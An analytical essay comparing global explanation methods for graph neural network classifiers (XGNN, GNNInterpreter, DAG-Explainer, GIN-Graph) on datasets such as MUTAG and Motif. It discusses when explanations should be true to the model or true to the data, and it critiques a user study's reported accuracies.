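People probably do judge classifiers by whether their explanations fit the domain, although Lv and Chen's user study did not measure trust. This is a weak standard. Yuan and colleagues saw carbon rings and NO2 in XGNN's graphs, noted that both are known to be mutagenic, and took this as a sign that the classifier may have learned the key patterns. But the carbon ring with NO2 hardly separates the classes of MUTAG, so a chemist could find this explanation reassuring for no good reason.

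Fitting the domain is also different from occurring in the data. The four infected students from Highschool fit the idea of a high-risk epidemic but occur in no graph. Conversely, two of DAG-Explainer's four structures for the ordinary epidemic include a risky contact that infected nobody. Lv and Chen admit that a person might not read this as "not risky", and call it an interesting difference between human and machine. Their response is sensible, but one could say the same of a strange structure from XGNN.

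An explanation that contradicts domain knowledge may still describe the classifier accurately, because the classifier itself may be wrong. *GNNXEMPLAR* (Armgaan, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes such a case for a GNN that classifies single nodes of a large graph. The method picks representative nodes for each class and has a language model write rules that describe them. In the Questions dataset, the nodes are users, and inactive users connect mainly to active ones. But the rule for the inactive class described users whose neighbours are also inactive.

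The rules for Questions agreed with the GNN on 92% of test nodes, so Armgaan and colleagues checked the GNN's predictions for the neighbours of inactive users and found that it classified them as inactive too. The rule accurately described the model's mistaken behaviour and helped explain why only 68% of its "inactive" predictions were right. Anyone who had rejected the rule because it contradicted the data would have missed this fault. The representative nodes were real, though, so the case does not show that finding faults requires structures from outside the data.

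### Familiar parts in an unfamiliar whole

The claim that an absent structure played no part in past decisions is literally true, since a classifier can't respond to something a graph does not contain. But a GNN responds to each atom's surroundings, not to whole structures. A structure may be absent only because its parts never appear together, even if each part is common.

GNNInterpreter's example for the mutagenic class, which has five NO2 groups, seems to be such a case. Wang and Shen tested whether the classifier responds to the number of these groups. They took 1,000 random graphs of 5 to 10 nodes and attached five groups of three nodes to each. They made some of the groups NO2 and filled the others at random.

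| NO2 groups attached | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graphs classified as mutagenic, out of 1,000 | 16 | 35 | 83 | 242 | 604 | 929 |

Almost none of these graphs could be real molecules, but they show that the classifier treats NO2 as evidence of mutagenicity. NO2 occurs throughout MUTAG, so the classifier probably uses it for real molecules too.

The size of the effect in random graphs does not match the data. The classifier called only 3.5% of the random graphs with one NO2 group mutagenic. Every compound in MUTAG has at least one nitro group, about two thirds are mutagenic, and the classifier gets 94.7% of test molecules right. Something else in real molecules must therefore make the classifier more likely to call them mutagenic. A person who learned from the random graphs that a mutagenic prediction requires about four NO2 groups would probably be wrong about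 most mutagenic molecules.

By contrast, no atom in MUTAG has surroundings like those of XGNN's oxygen with six bonds, so the input is unfamiliar from the first layer, and the argument from trust is strongest here. A program could distinguish the two cases by cutting an absent structure into smaller pieces, searching for each piece with VF2, and counting its support and denial.

### Inputs that change after deployment

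The assumption that future graphs will resemble the dataset is doubtful for MUTAG. All 188 molecules are nitro compounds, and a chemist would probably want predictions for other compounds as well. The classifier labeled 984 of 1,000 random graphs without NO2 as non-mutagenic. Wang and Shen conclude that it predicts this class by default, unless a graph contains enough evidence for the mutagenic class. The classifier could therefore label a compound non-mutagenic even though it causes mutations through a different chemical group. A subgraph meant to explain the non-mutagenic class can't show this default, because the default depends on what is missing from the graph.

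Their clearest example comes from the Motif dataset, which has a fifth class, Others, for graphs without any of the four complete motifs. The classifier was right on 99.64% of test graphs. But for the House-X and Complete-4 classes, GNNInterpreter produced graphs that scored 1.0 without matching the true motif.

Wang and Shen suspected that the classifier had learned a looser rule than the true one. They investigated this for House-X in four steps:

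1. They compared the generated graph with the true motif and noted what the two had in common. In both, nodes of certain colours had three or four neighbours of other colours.
2. They drew eight false motifs that share these properties but are not House-X.
3. They attached each false motif to the same node in each of 5,000 graphs. The right answer for all of these graphs was Others.
4. They fed the graphs to the classifier.

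The classifier labeled 99.8% of graphs with the true motif as House-X, but it also gave that label to between 55% and 88% of graphs with a false motif, depending on the motif. In the same test for Complete-4, it gave the Complete-4 label to about 60% of graphs with each of six false motifs, but to only 2 of 5,000 graphs with the seventh. Wang and Shen's guess at the Complete-4 rule was therefore close to what the classifier had learned, but not exact.

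How much this matters depends on the graphs the classifier is used on. If false motifs never appear, its accuracy stays at 99.6%. If one in ten new graphs contains a false House-X motif, and the classifier misclassifies two thirds of those, accuracy falls to about 93%. This drop would not show up in test accuracy, because the test graphs come from the same source as the training graphs.

A defender of Lv and Chen could answer that every neural network fails on some contrived input, so one more failure is no reason to distrust this network in particular. That is a good answer to XGNN's impossible atoms but a weaker one for Motif, where GNNInterpreter recovered the exact motif for two other classes, House and Complete-5. A wrong motif is informative because the search does not return one for every class.

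### What a filter can hide

Yue and colleagues distinguish explaining a dataset, which means describing patterns in the data, from explaining a model, which means describing what the model has learned. To explain a model, the model's output has to guide the search for an explanation. The two kinds of explanation may look alike if the model has learned the data perfectly, but they are still different.

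The difference matters most when a model has learned the data imperfectly, as the Motif classifier had. If someone ran DAG-Explainer on that classifier, the true House-X motif would have a self-support close to 1, because it occurs in every House-X graph and probably in very few others. The false motifs presumably occur in no graph, so gSpan would never list them. Leaving aside the unreliable scores of isolated subgraphs, DAG-Explainer would choose the true motif, as it would for a classifier that had learned the motif correctly, so the explanation would look correct and not reveal the fault.

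Methods that learn to imitate the data can have the same effect. Yue and colleagues compared GIN-Graph and GNNInterpreter on Motif and counted it as a failure of GNNInterpreter that it missed the true motif for House, House-X and Complete-4. When Wang and Shen had earlier got the wrong motif for House-X and Complete-4, they suspected the classifier, and their tests with false motifs proved them right. The two studies used different classifiers, so GNNInterpreter may really have failed in Yue and colleagues' study. But comparison with the true motif can't settle this, because a generator trained on pruned House-X graphs may well produce House-X even if the classifier would accept something else. Attaching the false motifs to whole graphs would have shown which method described the classifier better.

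GIN-Graph's limit on edges per node, which removes chains and nearly complete graphs, raises a similar problem. Yue and colleagues themselves write that such graphs highlight "the potential pitfalls of GNNs". A chain that the classifier confidently calls non-mutagenic may result from the same default that Wang and Shen found. The filter makes the explanations cleaner, but someone checking the classifier for faults would want to see the removed graphs.

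A strange structure can also wrongly suggest that the classifier is flawed. In XGNN's graphs, chlorine was typical of the non-mutagenic class, and combining it with bromine and fluorine always led to that class, but some mutagenic graphs also contained chlorine. Yuan and colleagues reason that if all graphs with chlorine should be non-mutagenic, these mutagenic graphs reveal a limitation of the classifier. They suggest emphasizing chlorine compounds more in training.

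The idea that chlorine means non-mutagenic came from the graphs XGNN generated, not from chemistry or a count of the molecules in MUTAG. A molecule can contain chlorine and be mutagenic because of something else in it. The five-atom graphs also have no correct label, since many of them may not be real compounds. Retraining the classifier to treat all chlorine compounds as harmless could introduce a fault. The first step should be to count how often chlorine occurs in each class, and the second to test the classifier on real chlorine compounds of known mutagenicity.

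Yuan and colleagues did not test their suspicion, but Wang and Shen tested theirs by building whole graphs with known correct answers, and the classifier failed on them.

Even Wang and Shen favour some restriction on the search. When they removed the term that keeps GNNInterpreter's graphs similar to the class average, they warned that the result might not show how the model classifies real data, "which is what we actually care about". They found the House-X fault with that term switched on. Structures that are close to the data but not in it may therefore be the best place to look for faults, because a classifier is more likely to be given one of them than a molecule containing an oxygen atom with six bonds.

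### True to the model or true to the data

Researchers who explain models of tabular data have had much the same dispute. They often divide a prediction among the input features with Shapley values, which SubgraphX uses for subgraphs. A program computes these values by adding the features in random order, so it needs the model's output when only some features are known. Researchers disagree about how to handle the missing ones.

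Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, compare two answers. If S is the set of known features, their values are

$$v_{\text{obs}}(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S], \qquad v_{\text{int}}(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)]$$

The observational version fills in the unknown features with values that tend to accompany the known ones. The interventional version ignores these correlations, so it may combine the height of a small child with the weight of an adult.

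Suppose a model outputs feature 1 and ignores feature 2. Both features average 0, have a correlation of 0.8 and follow a normal distribution, and the input is (1, 1). The interventional Shapley values are 1 for feature 1 and 0 for feature 2. In the observational version, knowing only feature 2 raises the expected output from 0 to 0.8. Feature 2 therefore adds 0.8 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, for an average of 0.4. Feature 1 gets the remaining 0.6.

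The interventional result is true to the model, which never uses feature 2, but the method tests the model on impossible inputs. The observational method credits features that the model ignores, though its result is true to the data, in which feature 2 carries information about the output.

Chen and colleagues argue that the choice depends on the purpose, and support this with two experiments. In the first, a model predicts whether loan applicants will default. For each applicant, they ranked the features by Shapley value and set up to ten of them, one after another, to their average values. Following the interventional ranking lowered the predicted risk much faster. An applicant who wants to know what to change needs this ranking, because changing a feature that the model ignores does not affect the prediction.

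The second experiment used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients. Chen and colleagues simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of the genes and trained a sparse linear model, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the rest. The observational ranking recovered more of the 40 genes. A biologist wants to learn about the genes rather than this particular model, so spreading the credit among correlated genes helps. But training a different linear model that spreads its weights across such groups could also have done this.

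Observational values can also help find faults. Chen and colleagues trained a model of mortality without body mass index, and the index still received credit because it is correlated with features the model did use. Observational values could likewise reveal that a model depends indirectly on a sensitive trait its makers deliberately left out. Finding faults therefore doesn't always require explanations that are true to the model. Chen and colleagues still recommend such explanations for most uses, since the aim is usually to explain the model itself.

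Some researchers disagree that the purpose should decide which version to use. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend the interventional version for almost every use, because they think the observational version confuses association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer the observational version for risk management, objecting that the interventional one tests the model where no data exist and can give correlated features implausibly large values. A later compromise keeps the interventional calculation but fills in the missing features only with realistic combinations. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) is closer to Chen and colleagues and finds the interventional version useful for sparse models and the observational version useful for highly correlated inputs.

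The comparison with graphs is imperfect because interventional Shapley values explain a real input and use impossible ones only in the calculation, whereas XGNN's explanation is itself an impossible graph. The comparison still helps to describe DAG-Explainer, which combines class scores that are true to the model with support and denial counts that are true to the data. These counts hardly change between very accurate classifiers, so they reveal little about how those classifiers differ.

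### The user study

Lv and Chen tested whether explanations help people predict a classifier's output. They recruited 40 postgraduates in computer science, 35 of them PhD students, and showed them 20 randomly chosen graphs from each dataset. The students had to predict the classifier's decision rather than the true label. Lv and Chen called the classes A and B to discourage guessing from background knowledge.

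For MUTAG, the students saw explanations of the mutagenic class only and selected the molecules that they thought the classifier would put in it.

| Network | Explanations | Mutagenic molecules selected | Other molecules selected | Average number selected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | DAG-Explainer | 35.0% | 16.3% | 5.1 | 0.623 |
| GCN | XGNN | 8.0% | 7.0% | 1.5 | 0.552 |
| GCN | Glocal | 80.7% | 91.3% | 17.2 | 0.462 |
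| GIN | DAG-Explainer | 18.7% | 6.7% | 2.5 | 0.607 |
| GIN | XGNN | 6.3% | 4.0% | 1.0 | 0.560 |
| GIN | Glocal | 18.3% | 9.7% | 2.8 | 0.588 |

To judge these accuracies, one needs to know how well a student would do by selecting nothing. Lv and Chen do not report how many of the 20 molecules the classifier called mutagenic, but the error rates allow an estimate. If π is that share, then

$$1 - \text{accuracy} = \pi \cdot \text{FNR} + (1 - \pi) \cdot \text{FPR}$$

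where FNR is the share of mutagenic molecules that students missed and FPR is the share of other molecules that they wrongly selected. For DAG-Explainer and the GCN, 0.377 = 0.650π + 0.163(1 − π), so π is 0.44. XGNN's row gives the same value. Selecting nothing would then score 0.56, slightly more than students achieved with XGNN's explanations.

The table is inconsistent, however. Glocal's row for the GCN gives 0.52 instead of 0.44, although the molecules should be the same. The average number of selected molecules fits neither value. In all six rows, it fits exactly 10 mutagenic molecules out of 20, in which case selecting nothing would score 0.50 and the accuracies for the GCN should be 0.593, 0.505 and 0.447. The averages also fit 30 students but can't come from all 40, since an average of whole numbers over 40 people is a multiple of 0.025 and 5.133 is not.

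The main result for the GCN is the same either way. With DAG-Explainer, students did better than if they had selected nothing, but only by one or two molecules out of 20. With XGNN, they did about as well as if they had selected nothing. They chose very few molecules, and these were almost as likely to be non-mutagenic as mutagenic. Lv and Chen's explanation is that XGNN's structures don't appear in the data, so students had nothing similar to look for.

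That is plausible, but XGNN's structures also contained impossible atoms, so the study can't show whether those atoms or the structures' absence from the dataset mattered more. A fairer test of the effect of absence would use valid structures missing from the dataset, such as some of those MAGE builds.

Glocal had the lowest accuracy for the GCN, although its structure occurs in every MUTAG molecule. The students who selected 17 of the 20 molecules followed the explanation correctly. An explanation that occurs in the data is therefore not useful if its structure fails to separate the classes.

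The advantage of DAG-Explainer is small elsewhere. For the GIN on MUTAG, it beat Glocal by 0.019, or less than half a molecule per student. On Highschool, students' accuracy was 0.850 with DAG-Explainer and 0.818 with Glocal. On Is_Acyclic, it was 0.910 and 0.898 for the GCN and 0.881 and 0.880 for the GIN, even though Glocal's explanation of the acyclic class for the GCN had much lower self-support than DAG-Explainer's. Students probably noticed that one set of structures had rings and the other did not, and used that difference instead of looking for exact matches. If so, a structure absent from the data, such as five fully connected nodes, might have helped them just as much, but Lv and Chen did not test XGNN's explanations on Is_Acyclic.

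The sample also affects what the MUTAG results mean in practice. About 66% of all MUTAG molecules are mutagenic, but at most about half of the 20 in the study were. Calling every molecule in the full dataset mutagenic would therefore be right more often than the students were with DAG-Explainer (62%).

All the graphs came from the classifiers' training data, so the study provides no evidence about new kinds of input. Lv and Chen also did not ask the students to find faults or to say how much they trusted the classifier. Their test was still more demanding than asking people which explanations they like, since people may prefer an explanation that does not help them predict the model's output. Armgaan and colleagues asked 60 participants for their preferences, and the participants chose explanations in words over drawings of subgraphs in 200 of 300 comparisons. For the one small and simple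 drawing, the preference was only 36 to 24, which could be chance.

### Which explanation suits which use

To predict what a classifier will do with familiar graphs, a person needs structures that occur in the data, cover much of the class and have high lift. Support and denial measure these properties. It doesn't matter for this purpose whether the classifier uses the structure itself or something that always appears beside it, because both lead to the same prediction. The natural test is to have people predict the classifier's output on held-out graphs and compare their accuracy with that of always picking the most common class.

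Finding faults requires a wider search, covering any graph that could reach the classifier. If a program checks the valency of every molecule before classifying it, an oxygen with six bonds will never reach the classifier, so a high score for it matters little in practice. But a valid compound missing from the dataset could reach it, and excluding that compound from the search could hide a fault. A high score only suggests a fault, and the next step is to build whole graphs with known answers, as Wang and Shen did for House-X. Explanations from the data also help find faults, particularly mistakes on familiar inputs like the one in Questions.

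A chemist who wants to learn about mutagenicity itself needs counts based on the true labels. Comparing several classifiers also helps, because equally accurate ones can rely on different members of a correlated group, as in the gene experiment. A structure that is absent from the data can't be evidence about chemistry, however highly it scores. But if it is a valid compound, a chemist could make it and run the Ames test.
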